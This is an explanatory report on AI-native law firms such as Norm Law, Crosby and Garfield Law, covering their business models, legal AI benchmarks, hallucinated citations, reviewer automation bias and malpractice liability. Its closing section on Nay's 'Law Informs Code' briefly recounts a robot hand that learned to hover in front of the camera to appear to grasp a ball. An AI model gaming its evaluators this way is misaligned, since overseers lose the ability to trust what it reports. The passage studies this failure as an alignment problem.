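Kan gave his own explanation on Twitter about a year after the closure. He advised other founders not to build a services company, because managing so many people was a lot of work for too little reward. He also thought Atrium should have spent longer before its launch finding something distinctive to offer, kept its team smaller and changed its business model sooner. He blamed the cost of the San Francisco area and hinted that he had lost motivation. Rakow had left in April 2019.

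When Kan closed Atrium, he told TechCrunch that the company had failed to work out how to be more efficient than a traditional law firm, according to the article as reposted by Practice Source. This is the problem that AI most clearly helps with. *Atrium Law's Pivot Puts $75M Into Legal Disruption Perspective* (Strom, 2020) reports Kan's estimate that Atrium's software saved a lawyer about five hours on a typical venture deal. Software of that period could fill in standard forms, but it was poor at reading an unfamiliar contract and suggesting changes, which language models can now do.

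AI also makes it easier for lawyers and programmers to work together. Hans Kim, an Atrium partner, told Strom in 2018 that building a law firm and a software company at once had been "incredibly challenging", partly because the two professions talked so differently. Norm Ai's legal engineers now write software themselves, so they have less to explain to programmers.

Kan's complaint about managing people still applies. Norm Ai employs 50 legal engineers as well as its programmers, and Norm Law has hired more than a dozen partners, who are among the most expensive people in the profession to employ. AI may even make it harder for a company to stand out, since every competitor can rent the same language models.

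Using AI also doesn't settle how a law firm should price its work. Kan wished that Atrium had moved sooner to a "flat rate hourly model", apparently meaning one hourly rate for all its lawyers, which is close to the system Norm Law rejects. But Atrium's memberships had a particular weakness, because a start-up that pays $500 a month for unlimited consultations has an incentive to ask for a lot of them. Norm Law also lets clients call a partner as often as they like, but they have normally agreed to pay for a whole deal first.

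One former client, David Park of KippoApp, complained in a comment on TechCrunch's article that Atrium's pricing kept changing and that its lawyers constantly made typos in legal forms. Artificial Lawyer's *Atrium Kills Re-Birth Plan, Hands Back $$$* (2020) reprinted the comment. One client's complaint is weak evidence, but AI would probably have caught the typos without fixing the pricing problem.

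Atrium may also have needed more time. Strom concluded that a law firm built around software would probably need more than $75 million and several years. Norm Ai has raised over three times that amount. Clearspire, an even earlier firm with the same two-part structure, opened in 2010 and closed after four years. Norm Law has been open for only one year, and Atrium had just raised its $65 million at the same age.

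### Crosby and General Legal

A lawyer and an engineer founded Crosby in New York in 2024. It reviews the routine contracts that companies sign when they sell to each other, such as non-disclosure agreements. Sacra's *Crosby* reports that, like Norm, it has both a law firm, Crosby Legal PLLC, and a company, Crosby Legal Inc., and puts the price at about $400 a review.

A client sends Crosby a contract by email or through the messaging service Slack. The software identifies the contract's type and urgency, then passes it to one of Crosby's lawyers with suggested changes and warnings. The lawyer concentrates on the difficult points, so a review that might have taken hours often takes 30 minutes. Lawyers also mark where the software fell short, which helps train it. By October 2025, Crosby's median turnaround was 58 minutes and it was handling 1,000 contracts every three weeks, according to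 Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster*. At $400 each, that would come to roughly $7 million a year.

Crosby has since grown to more than 100 customers, including the property companies Tishman Speyer and Starwood, according to Lux Capital's *We're Backing Crosby to End the Billiable Hour for Laywers*. Lux co-led Crosby's latest funding round, so it has a reason to present the company favorably. It says Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used to wait days for its law firm and now gets contracts back in hours. It also says Crosby cut Cursor's review time by 50%, but going from days to hours would save much more than half, so the two claims probably refer to different things. Neither measures the quality of the reviews.

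Crosby's latest round raised $60 million, bringing its total to about $86 million. Bain Capital Ventures, which has also invested in Norm Ai, took part in all three of Crosby's rounds, according to Global Legal Post's *Cooley-backed contract review start-up Crosby raises $60m in fresh funding*. Crosby says it has negotiated contracts worth just over $1 billion. That figure has the same weakness as Norm Ai's $30 trillion, since a few very large contracts could account for most of it.

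Crosby is also building a tool that pools anonymised data from its clients' contracts to predict which terms the other side will accept. The tool could shorten negotiations considerably, but it raises the confidentiality problem described earlier for Norm Ai's overlays.

General Legal offered almost the same service to start-ups, advertising a price of $500 a deal and a one-hour turnaround. Its founders came from Casetext, a legal AI company, and had raised $11.5 million within three months of the official launch, according to Artificial Lawyer's *NewMod General Legal Hits $11.5m Funding in 3 Months* (2026).

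Stanford CodeX's index entry, *General Legal*, now lists the firm as "no longer active as an independent vendor", which could mean that it closed or that another company bought it. The entry could also be wrong. The index's entry for Norm Ai is well out of date, and in July Artificial Lawyer still named General Legal among the firms that would benefit from interest in Norm Ai. If the entry is right, clear prices and experienced founders weren't enough to keep General Legal independent for long.

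### Garfield Law

Garfield Law helps small businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms there, authorised it in spring 2025 and called it the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Garfield acts only for the person claiming the money and charges £2 for a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025).

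A client uploads the unpaid invoice and the contract. The software drafts the letters and court documents and guides the client through the small claims process, but takes each step only after the client approves it. Before authorising the firm, the SRA reviewed how it would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software can't suggest case law, which language models sometimes invent. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the software produces.

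The founder, Philip Young, spent two years building and testing the system. At first he read the documents it generated for live claims, and he planned to check only a sample once he was confident in them, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

In 2026 Garfield won its first reported trial, recovering £7,000 in unpaid fees for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, at Wandsworth County Court. Slaughter and May, a large London law firm, reports that Garfield's AI had prepared the case from the first letter onwards, including the reply to a counterclaim and four witness statements. A barrister argued the case in court and said it had been hard-fought and depended on what the two sides had agreed orally.

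Taquidir's court win is the best outside evidence any of these firms can offer, but it doesn't prove much. The court decided that Taquidir was owed the money. It didn't assess the drafting, and the judge didn't comment on Garfield's role. A strong claim with a good barrister might have won even with mediocre documents.

Garfield reports more than 600 claims started and more than £500,000 recovered or resolved. That is around £830 per claim, although some claims are probably still in progress. Few solicitors could chase a debt of that size at a profit, and Young argues that small businesses often gave up on such debts because of the cost. If so, much of what Garfield does is work no lawyer was doing before, whereas Norm Law has to win most of its deals from other firms.

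In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second firm of this kind, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*).

### Eudia Counsel and Lawhive

Eudia, a Californian company, sells an AI platform to the legal departments of large companies. In June 2025 the Arizona Supreme Court approved its law firm, Eudia Counsel, as an ABS, which lets Eudia own it outright. The firm opened in September to work on contracts and on due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. *Legal AI startup Eudia opens law firm under Arizona program* (Merken, 2025) lists DHL, Duracell and Cargill among the platform's customers and reports that the law firm would serve similar ones. It also says KPMG opened an Arizona law firm in February 2025, becoming the first Big Four accounting firm able to practise law in the United States.

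In February 2025 Eudia announced a funding round of up to $105 million, led by General Catalyst, which had also invested in Atrium. In July 2025 Eudia bought Johnson Hana, a European legal services company with more than 300 lawyers. Eudia's chief executive, Omar Haroun, would not discuss prices when interviewed for *Meet the $100M AI startup that wants to kill the billable hour* (Lichtenberg, 2025). DHL's general counsel said that years of work with Eudia had produced "considerable savings", but he gave no figures. Most of those years came before Eudia's law firm, Eudia Counsel, opened, so the savings are evidence for the software rather than the law firm.

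Lawhive, a British company, handles divorces, landlord-tenant disputes, property sales and similar matters for individuals and small businesses. It has raised more than $115 million and runs two regulated law firms in Britain and an ABS in Arizona. About 500 lawyers work through its platform, and its annual revenue exceeds $35 million, according to its chief executive, Pierre Proner (Kahn, 2026, *Lawhive, a startup using AI to reimagine the general practice law firm*).

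Proner also said that revenue had grown sevenfold in a year. But in September 2025 Lawhive bought Woodstock Legal Services, an English law firm whose lawyers work much like independent consultants (Sandhu, 2025, *Lawhive acquires Woodstock Legal*). It also bought a firm in Arizona. Some of the new revenue presumably came from those firms, but Lawhive hasn't said how much. Eudia's *ALSP Lawhive Buys Woodstock As SMB Market Evolves* describes the deal more as part of an investor-funded buying spree than as a success for AI.

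Proner also said that Lawhive's lawyers earn up to 2.8 times what they would at a traditional practice. If 500 lawyers shared the whole $35 million equally, each would get $70,000, and Lawhive would have nothing left for other expenses. Many of them may work part-time or have joined recently, but the typical lawyer's earnings from the platform are probably well below that maximum.

Lawhive originally tried to sell its software to small law firms. Proner found that they were reluctant to buy it, partly because lawyers feared that spending less time on a case would make their fees harder to justify, although many already charged fixed fees. So charging fixed fees doesn't automatically make a law firm keen on AI, even though faster work should make those fees more profitable.

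Other founders give similar reasons for selling legal services instead of tools. Haroun concluded that Eudia couldn't succeed by selling AI tools alone, and Daniels, Crosby's chief executive, noticed that many lawyers hardly used their AI tools. Kan drew the opposite lesson from Atrium. The rapid growth of Harvey and Legora partly supports him, since both sell software to lawyers and earn far more than any of these law firms is known to.

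### Was Norm Law the first AI-native law firm?

Norm Law opened in November 2025, after Crosby, Garfield and Eudia Counsel. Two months earlier, Haroun had called Eudia Counsel "the first AI-native law firm". Lawhive calls itself the world's first and dates its founding to 2021 (Kahn gives 2020), but it began by selling software. LawNext reported when Norm Law launched that Garfield claimed only to be the first such firm regulated by the SRA.

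Norm Law was not the first such firm, but it may have been the first AI-native firm set up mainly to act as outside counsel to large financial institutions, since none of the earlier firms specialises in that. Samir Kaul of Khosla Ventures made a stronger claim in the Series C announcement, saying that Nay had built "the only credible path to AI-native legal work at institutional scale". That is hard to defend because Eudia serves some of the world's largest companies, although its law firm appears to handle parts of deals more than whole ones.

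There is no agreed test for whether a law firm is "AI-native", and not every firm wants the label. Blackletter, which has offices in Toronto and New York, charges fixed fees and builds its own AI tools for its lawyers. It raised $6 million in November 2026 and has attracted 75 clients since June. But its co-founder Jonathan Rosenbluth, formerly of the AI company Cohere, rejects the term because he thinks it suggests "cheap and fast". He told Riehl (2026), in BetaKit's *Why an ex-Cohere leader doesn’t want you to call…*, that nobody calls a law firm that uses Word "Microsoft-native". He has a commercial reason to say this, but Norm Law regularly recruits famous partners, which suggests that it worries about giving the same impression.

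### Routine contracts and complex deals

The amounts raised below belong to the technology company or group behind each law firm.

| Firm | Legal form | Clients | Work | Price | Raised | Outside evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Law | New York law firm affiliated with Norm Ai | Large financial institutions | Deals, investment funds, SEC rules | Agreed per deal or document; amounts not public | Over $260 million | None published |
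| Crosby | Law firm paired with a company | Start-ups and larger companies | Routine commercial contracts | About $400 a review | About $86 million | None published |
| Garfield Law | Regulated English company | Small businesses | Debts up to £10,000 | £2 a letter | Not given | One reported win at trial |
| Eudia Counsel | Arizona ABS | Large companies | Contracts, due diligence | Not public | Up to $105 million | None for the law firm |
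| Lawhive | Two British firms and an Arizona ABS | Individuals and small businesses | Divorce, tenancy, property | Not given | Over $115 million | None published |
| General Legal | Law firm; ownership not given | Start-ups | Commercial contracts | $500 a deal | $11.5 million | Listed as inactive |

Norm Law's work is the most complex in the table. The March column in Bloomberg Law, whose author advises Eudia, divides legal work into "industrial" work, which is repetitive and high-volume, and "judgment" work, which depends on experience and relationships. Large firms sell the two together, and the column compares them to a cinema that sells tickets because of a film's star but makes its money on popcorn.

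Crosby mainly sells repetitive legal work. Norm Law wants to sell that work, done by agents, along with the services of well-known partners who would attract clients. In that respect it looks more like the traditional firms it competes with than like Crosby or Garfield.

High volume makes the software easier to improve. At Crosby's 2025 pace, its lawyers could correct the software on 1,000 contracts every three weeks, most of them short and similar. Norm Law will see far fewer $80 million warehouse loans, and each involves a longer agreement, where mistakes are more expensive. If Crosby's contract reviews prove good, that would support the idea that an agent can do the first pass on a loan agreement, but it wouldn't show that Norm Law can handle the whole loan for less than a traditional firm.

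Atrium is the closest precedent for some of Norm Law's work. Norm Law's practice for start-ups and venture capital does the work that Atrium couldn't make efficient enough, so if Norm Law ever publishes what its venture deals cost, those figures should be a fairly direct test of how much difference AI has made.

### Firms built and firms bought

Norm Law, Crosby and Garfield started as new firms, while Lawhive is buying existing firms and moving them onto its platform. Lawhive can do this because England and Arizona let non-lawyers own law firms. Norm Ai couldn't buy a New York firm this way.

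An existing law firm has clients, revenue and lawyers who know those clients. It also has established ways of working, which may be harder to change at the firms Lawhive buys because Lawhive promises them they will keep their professional identity and legal independence. A new firm can organize all its work around AI from the start, but it has no clients and no past deals to learn from. Norm Law has partly solved this problem by hiring experienced partners from large firms.

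The sudden collapse of Weil, Gotshal & Manges in the autumn of 2026 gave Crosby a chance to buy parts of an established law firm. Weil was one of the best-known firms in New York, with revenue of more than $2 billion the year before, but a series of partners left and on 10 November the rest voted to dissolve it. Crosby had already bid for some of its assets, as The Information's *Legal AI Startup Bids for Assets of Fallen Law Firm Weil Gotshal* first reported. It wanted Weil's brand and internal data, including templates for merger agreements that don't belong to any client, and hoped to recruit some of the firm's roughly 1,200 lawyers. These details come from 董's *百年律所Weil Gotshal轰然倒塌，AI初创公司Crosby递交收购意向书*, a Chinese summary of the report, which also gives Crosby's latest valuation as $400 million.

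Two other AI law firms, Scissero and Vetta, were also interested in Weil's records, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle The Warm Body of Weil Gotshal* (2026). The bids suggest that records of past deals are now scarcer than AI models, which anyone can rent. Crosby may also be planning to move towards Norm Law's kind of work, since a firm that meant only to review sales contracts would have little use for merger templates.

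LawFuel warns that confidentiality and lawyers' duties to former clients could prevent a buyer from using much of what Weil leaves behind. Norm Law can more easily draw on its clients' own past deals, including those that other law firms handled.

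## How reliable is AI legal work, and who answers for its errors?

Neither Norm Ai nor Norm Law has published accuracy figures for the agents or for the finished work after attorney review. Nay told AI and the Future of Law that Norm Ai's benchmarks, the standard tests of what its agents can and can't do, are proprietary. The closest thing to a public score is one client's impression, the "almost 100%" that Prudential's head of marketing strategy gave for reviews of marketing material.

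A chart in Norm Ai's *Building the frontier of Agentic Law* shows how often eight OpenAI and Anthropic models reached the same conclusion when they answered a legal question more than once. The rates ranged from 80% to 94%, and Norm Ai concludes that such models are not ready for high-stakes legal work. But the rates don't measure accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

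More evidence may come from Norm Ai's research group. *The Legal AGI Lab*, the group's website, lists a benchmark that it is developing with Norm Law's partners and a study of whether legal professionals can tell an agent's work from an expert's. The study would not show whether the agent's work is accurate, because a contract review can read exactly like an expert's and still miss a clause.

For now, clients have to rely on testimonials, and the clients quoted in the Series C announcement are also investors. Testimonials are reasonable evidence that the work was fast, the price acceptable and the partners responsive, but they are poor evidence of accuracy because clients can't report errors they haven't noticed. Blackstone's own lawyers can check Norm Law's work, but if they had to check all of it, Blackstone would have little reason to hire the firm. A better test would be to pay another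 law firm to review twenty finished deals and count the errors.

### Tests of complete legal tasks

The best public evidence on work like Norm Law's comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark, which Harvey released in May 2026. In each task, an AI agent gets a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of work. In one example, a client is buying a company, and the agent must report on every contract that restricts a change of owner. That task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents, according to ClawdBytes (2026). The agent passes only if it meets all 57.

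Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed only 7.1% of the tasks. Two outside testers have since run newer models on Harvey's 120 private tasks, which the models' developers can't see in advance. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 has the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, at 20.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the best score in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), updated on 19 November, at 27.1%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the testers used different AI judges and somewhat different rules, and Harvey has revised the tasks. Still, the models have clearly improved a lot in six months.

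The same models score much higher when each criterion is counted separately. Astra for Law met 94.4% of the individual criteria and Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3%. Their scores on whole tasks are lower because small error rates add up. If an agent had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 35 criteria, and its errors were independent, it would meet all 35 only about 27% of the time.

Which score matters more depends on how the work will be used. Harvey argues that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because the missing two could change the price of the deal. That is right for a report that goes straight to the client. For a first draft that an attorney will correct, the 96% score is more informative because most of the work is already done, although the attorney doesn't know which 4% is wrong.

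Harvey also has a commercial reason to set a hard test, because it sells software meant to make these models more reliable. Neither outside tester reports how human lawyers score on the same tasks, and a good associate's first draft might well fail most of them too.

Gemini 4 Argon met 97.3% of the criteria in company mergers and acquisitions and 97.1% in real estate, both slightly above its average. Norm Law works in both areas, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents do better or worse than that. They might do better because they come with the partners' guidance and the client's past deals, which the benchmark doesn't provide, or worse on documents messier than Harvey's.

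Artificial Analysis also checks whether the agent made anything up. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 serious fabrications per task, or about one every 33 tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria, 96.0%, but averaged 1.68 serious fabrications per task, so a client who looked only at the criteria would have picked the model that made up far more.

Checking helps agents as well as people. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that reviewed and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while agents that skipped the review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large relative to the best score of 7.1%, but they may simply reflect better models checking their work more often.

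The results are similar outside law. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

### Legal research

Legal research means finding the statutes and court decisions that answer a question. In 2023 some suppliers advertised AI research tools as free of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models make up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024), a Stanford study, tested these claims. The tools looked up legal sources before answering but still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lawyers still quote those figures, though the tools in the study are more than two years old.

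By the summer of 2025, AI was beating lawyers on ordinary research questions. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), six large law firms helped write 200 questions about US law. ChatGPT, three legal AI products and a group of lawyers from one US firm answered them. The lawyers had two weeks and could use anything except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the marks, and the quality of the sources for most of the rest.

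The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. When the AI did better on a question, it led by an average of 31 points, compared with 9 points when the lawyers did better. The lawyers may have lost some marks because their short answers left out points in the reference answers. Suppliers could also withdraw before publication, and Ambrogi (2025) considers the study weaker because the three biggest AI research platforms didn't take part.

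Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests newer models on harder questions. An agent can search for cases and read them before it writes an answer. An AI judge then grades the answer against a lawyer's list of required points. The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, earned 90.6% of the available points but got everything right on only 55.3% of the questions.

| Test | Kind of work | Best model | Completely right | Partial credit |
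|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, late 2026 | Complete legal tasks | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Complete legal tasks | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Vals AI, August 2026 | US legal research | Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 90.6% |

The models did worst when they had to reconcile disagreements between courts or states. Across all the models, 20.7% of those answers were completely right, compared with 28.4% overall. They did best on questions about how a set of regulations fits together, with 37.8% completely right. That is encouraging for Norm Ai, which started by turning regulations into agents, and for Norm Law's advice on SEC rules.

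### People working with AI

Benchmarks usually test AI alone, but at Norm Law an attorney works on the AI's output. The closest evidence on that arrangement comes from randomized trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets to use AI.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first controlled trial of AI assistance in legal work. Law students completed realistic legal tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without, and their work was graded blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

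A later trial had better results. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, students who used a legal research tool called Vincent AI, and students who had no AI. Clio, which now owns Vincent, puts the number of students at 137 in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), says the six tasks resembled a junior associate's work. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130% where the gains were statistically significant.

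These are the most convincing results in favour of AI-assisted legal work, because the students had real tools and the comparison was fair. They are also old, since o1-preview dates from 2024 and current models are far better. But the students were not experienced partners, and they used the AI as an assistant while they worked. At Norm Law, the agent finishes before the attorney starts, so she has to find mistakes in work she took no part in.

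### Invented citations

The best-known AI errors in law are citations of cases that don't exist. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since kept a database of court decisions involving such errors. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

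The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found only 117 in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though he may add more later. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

Charlotin's total includes only errors that somebody noticed. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. More people also use AI now than in 2023, so the number of cases can't show the error rate.

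Subtler mistakes may be replacing invented cases. An AI can cite a real case for something the court never decided, or rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned. Free databases make it easy to check whether a case exists, but Hicks writes that somebody has to read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the argument.

Norm Law's work mostly avoids the problem of fake citations, but its mistakes are harder to catch, which is a worse problem. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers look up the citations and have good reason to tell the judge about a fake one. If the agent misses a clause in a loan negotiation, the lender's lawyers, who wrote it, have no reason to mention it, and no public database counts missed clauses.

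### How much does human review help?

Norm Law's main safeguard is the attorney who approves each piece of work, so the protection depends on how many of the agent's errors she catches.

Suppose a set of loan agreements contains 100 issues that the client should know about, and the agent misses six. (The numbers are invented, but the agent's 94% rate is close to Astra for Law's.) A careful reviewer catches four of those six, while one who is tired or trusts the agent too much catches two.

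| | Agent misses | Reviewer catches | Client never hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Tired or over-trusting reviewer | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Worse agent, careful reviewer | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The last two rows end with the same number of errors. The agent in the last row misses twice as many issues, but its reviewer catches more of them. So if Norm Ai halved its agents' errors and the attorneys reviewed less carefully as a result, its clients might be no better off.

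How the attorney does the review also matters. If she reads only the agent's list of problems, she can remove false alarms and correct the ranking, but she will catch none of the 6 issues the agent missed. To find those, she has to read the agreement itself, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Under a fixed price, the firm pays for that time.

Research in other fields gives good reason to worry that reviewers will trust AI too much, a problem psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. When the computer failed to point out an event, the people using it were more likely to miss the event than people working without a computer. A lawyer who misses a clause because the AI didn't flag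 it makes the same kind of error.

Experienced professionals are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often are. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Norm Law's practice of hiring senior lawyers therefore looks sensible, though reading scans is quite different from reading contracts.

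*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 working paper, reported that law students using o1-preview handed in some hallucinated material that they had failed to catch. Students using Vincent handed in about as much of it as students with no AI.

Policies and training don't prevent AI errors by themselves. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with quotations that didn't exist. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After someone pointed out the error, he only removed the quotation marks, so the brief still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500 but didn't penalize the firm.

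Norm Law could fairly easily measure how often its attorneys catch problems that its agents miss. It could occasionally delete a real problem from an agent's list before the attorney sees it, record whether she finds the problem, and restore it before the work goes out. Doing this on a few hundred documents would show whether attorneys catch two thirds of the agents' misses or one third. The firm could also have an attorney read the draft before she sees the list, which should reduce automation bias but would take longer.

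### The lawyer's duties

Under the professional rules, lawyers are responsible for their work whatever tools they use. A lawyer must be competent, which includes understanding the technology she relies on. She must also supervise the people who help her, and partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm follows the rules.

In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become experts. It also covers keeping clients' information confidential and, in some circumstances, telling clients about the use of AI. The opinion isn't binding, because each state sets its own rules, but disciplinary authorities and courts take such opinions seriously. The New York City Bar published similar guidance the following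 month.

Under Opinion 512, how much of an AI's work a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task, and she doesn't have to redo all of it. In one example close to Norm Law's business, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all herself if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate.

That example shows why Norm Ai's unpublished tests matter. If the tests are good and Norm Law's attorneys know the results, they can reasonably check some documents lightly. Without such results, they should read nearly everything. The tests would also have to cover the kind of document being checked, since a good score on venture financings is weak evidence of accuracy on warehouse loans.

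The opinion also affects Norm Law's pricing, because it warns that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes a task much faster. The fixed-price firm in the earlier example cut its price by a fifth, and a firm that kept the old price would run a greater risk of charging an unreasonable fee.

Courts have since become stricter about checking. UNC Law Library reports that one state has changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer said she hadn't used generative AI to write that section, and the court didn't determine where the cases came from. It still referred her to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY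 #22* (2026).

### Who pays for a missed clause?

A client who wants compensation normally has to sue for malpractice, which means professional negligence.

Suppose the draft agreement for the $80 million warehouse loan contains a clause that raises the interest rate by one percentage point if the warehouses are ever less than 85% full. The agent misses it, the attorney at Norm Law doesn't notice, and the fund signs. Two years later a large tenant leaves. The higher rate costs the fund $800,000 a year for the remaining three years of the loan, or $2.4 million in total. (All of this is invented.)

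The fund hired Norm Law, so it would sue Norm Law. In New York, it would have to prove that the firm fell short of the ordinary skill and care of the profession, and that the fund would have avoided the loss if the firm had done its job. The firm could not defend itself by blaming the agent, although using one would not by itself prove carelessness. The court would ask whether a reasonably careful lawyer would have found the clause and told the client about it.

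The second requirement is often harder to meet. Norm Law could argue that the lender would have insisted on the clause and that the fund, which was in a hurry, would have signed anyway. If the court agreed, the fund would recover nothing. But if the lender would have accepted a half-point increase instead, the fund's loss would be $1.2 million.

Some clients will also discover a mistake too late to sue, since a bad clause can go unnoticed for years. A client in New York generally has three years to sue for malpractice, counted from the mistake and not from its discovery. The fund still has about a year left to sue when the tenant leaves. If the tenant had left in the fourth year, the claim would probably have been too late, unless Norm Law had kept working for the fund on the same matter.

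Winning the case doesn't guarantee payment either. Norm Law is a limited liability partnership, so its partners are generally not personally liable for one another's mistakes. A partner is liable for her own negligence and for that of people under her direct supervision. It is unclear whether that would extend to an AI agent, but it may not matter, because a partner who failed to supervise the agent properly would herself be negligent.

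Most law firms carry malpractice insurance, although New York doesn't require it. A policy normally covers negligent legal work up to a limit, after the firm pays a deductible. It usually covers claims made while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier, so the firm has to keep renewing it. An ordinary policy would probably cover the missed clause, since the claim is about the attorney's work. But insurers can exclude losses connected with AI, and a broad exclusion would leave a firm that uses AI for nearly everything with little coverage.

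Norm Law hasn't disclosed its insurance, which is one of the most useful things a client could ask about because the firm is about a year old and may have few assets of its own. The $120 million went to Norm Ai, which the fund didn't hire.

### What would Norm Ai owe?

If Norm Law misses a clause, the firm and the responsible attorneys answer to the client. Norm Ai itself gives no legal advice. In its coverage of the Series C, LawNext wrote that the arrangement puts the company's AI "directly on the hook" for the quality of the work, unlike a software supplier's technology. This is legally misleading, because an AI agent can't be sued or disciplined.

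LawNext has a point commercially. Losing a large malpractice case at Norm Law would hurt Norm Ai much more than a law firm's mistake in a Word document would hurt Microsoft, because Norm Ai and Norm Law share a name, clients and a reputation. The law firm is also the best advertisement for Norm Ai's agents.

Norm Law could try to recover its loss from Norm Ai, but software contracts usually make this difficult. The supplier typically doesn't promise accurate results, requires the customer to check them, and excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. It also commonly limits its total liability to about what the customer paid in the previous year. Norm Ai's contract with Norm Law is unpublished and may give the firm more protection.

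Law firms have much less freedom to protect themselves. New York's rules forbid lawyers to limit their malpractice liability to a client in advance. So if Norm Ai's contract follows the usual pattern, Norm Law would owe its clients the full loss but could recover only part of it, or nothing, from Norm Ai, whose agent missed the clause. Norm Law would also have reason to hesitate before suing its main supplier.

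The fund could sue Norm Ai directly, but that would be a harder case. The fund has lost only money, and courts are generally reluctant to make one business pay for another's financial losses when the two have no contract, as is the case here for the loan work. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, though, so a client with a large enough loss might still try.

If an investment adviser uses Norm Ai's software without Norm Law, and its compliance team approves a misleading advertisement that the software's agent passed, the SEC will hold the adviser responsible. The adviser can recover from Norm Ai only what their contract allows. Blackstone and Bain Capital use both the law firm and the software. They can sue Norm Law if it does bad work on a deal, but they probably bear most of the risk themselves when their own staff rely on Norm Ai's agents.

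## Can law guide and check AI agents?

Investment advisers answer to the SEC for what their AI agents tell clients, so Norm Ai sells them supervisory agents that check those messages, ideally before a client sees them. Nay also argues more broadly that law is the most legitimate statement of human values available, and that AI agents should take their aims and limits from it.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It is hard because nobody can describe everything they want in advance, and a system that follows an incomplete description may do something its designers did not intend.

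### The argument of "Law Informs Code"

Nay set out his case in *Law Informs Code* (2022), a year before he founded Norm Ai. He explains that developers train many AI agents by scoring their actions, so the agents learn to do whatever scores well. Developers can score only a small sample of the situations an agent will meet, so the scores always leave something out. In one of Nay's examples, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, and people watching through a camera judged whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The mistake is easy to fix once seen, but experienced researchers hadn't foreseen it.

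More detailed rules help less than one might expect. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets, even though speed limits are among the simplest laws. More capable AI can make the problem worse because it is better at finding gaps in the instructions.

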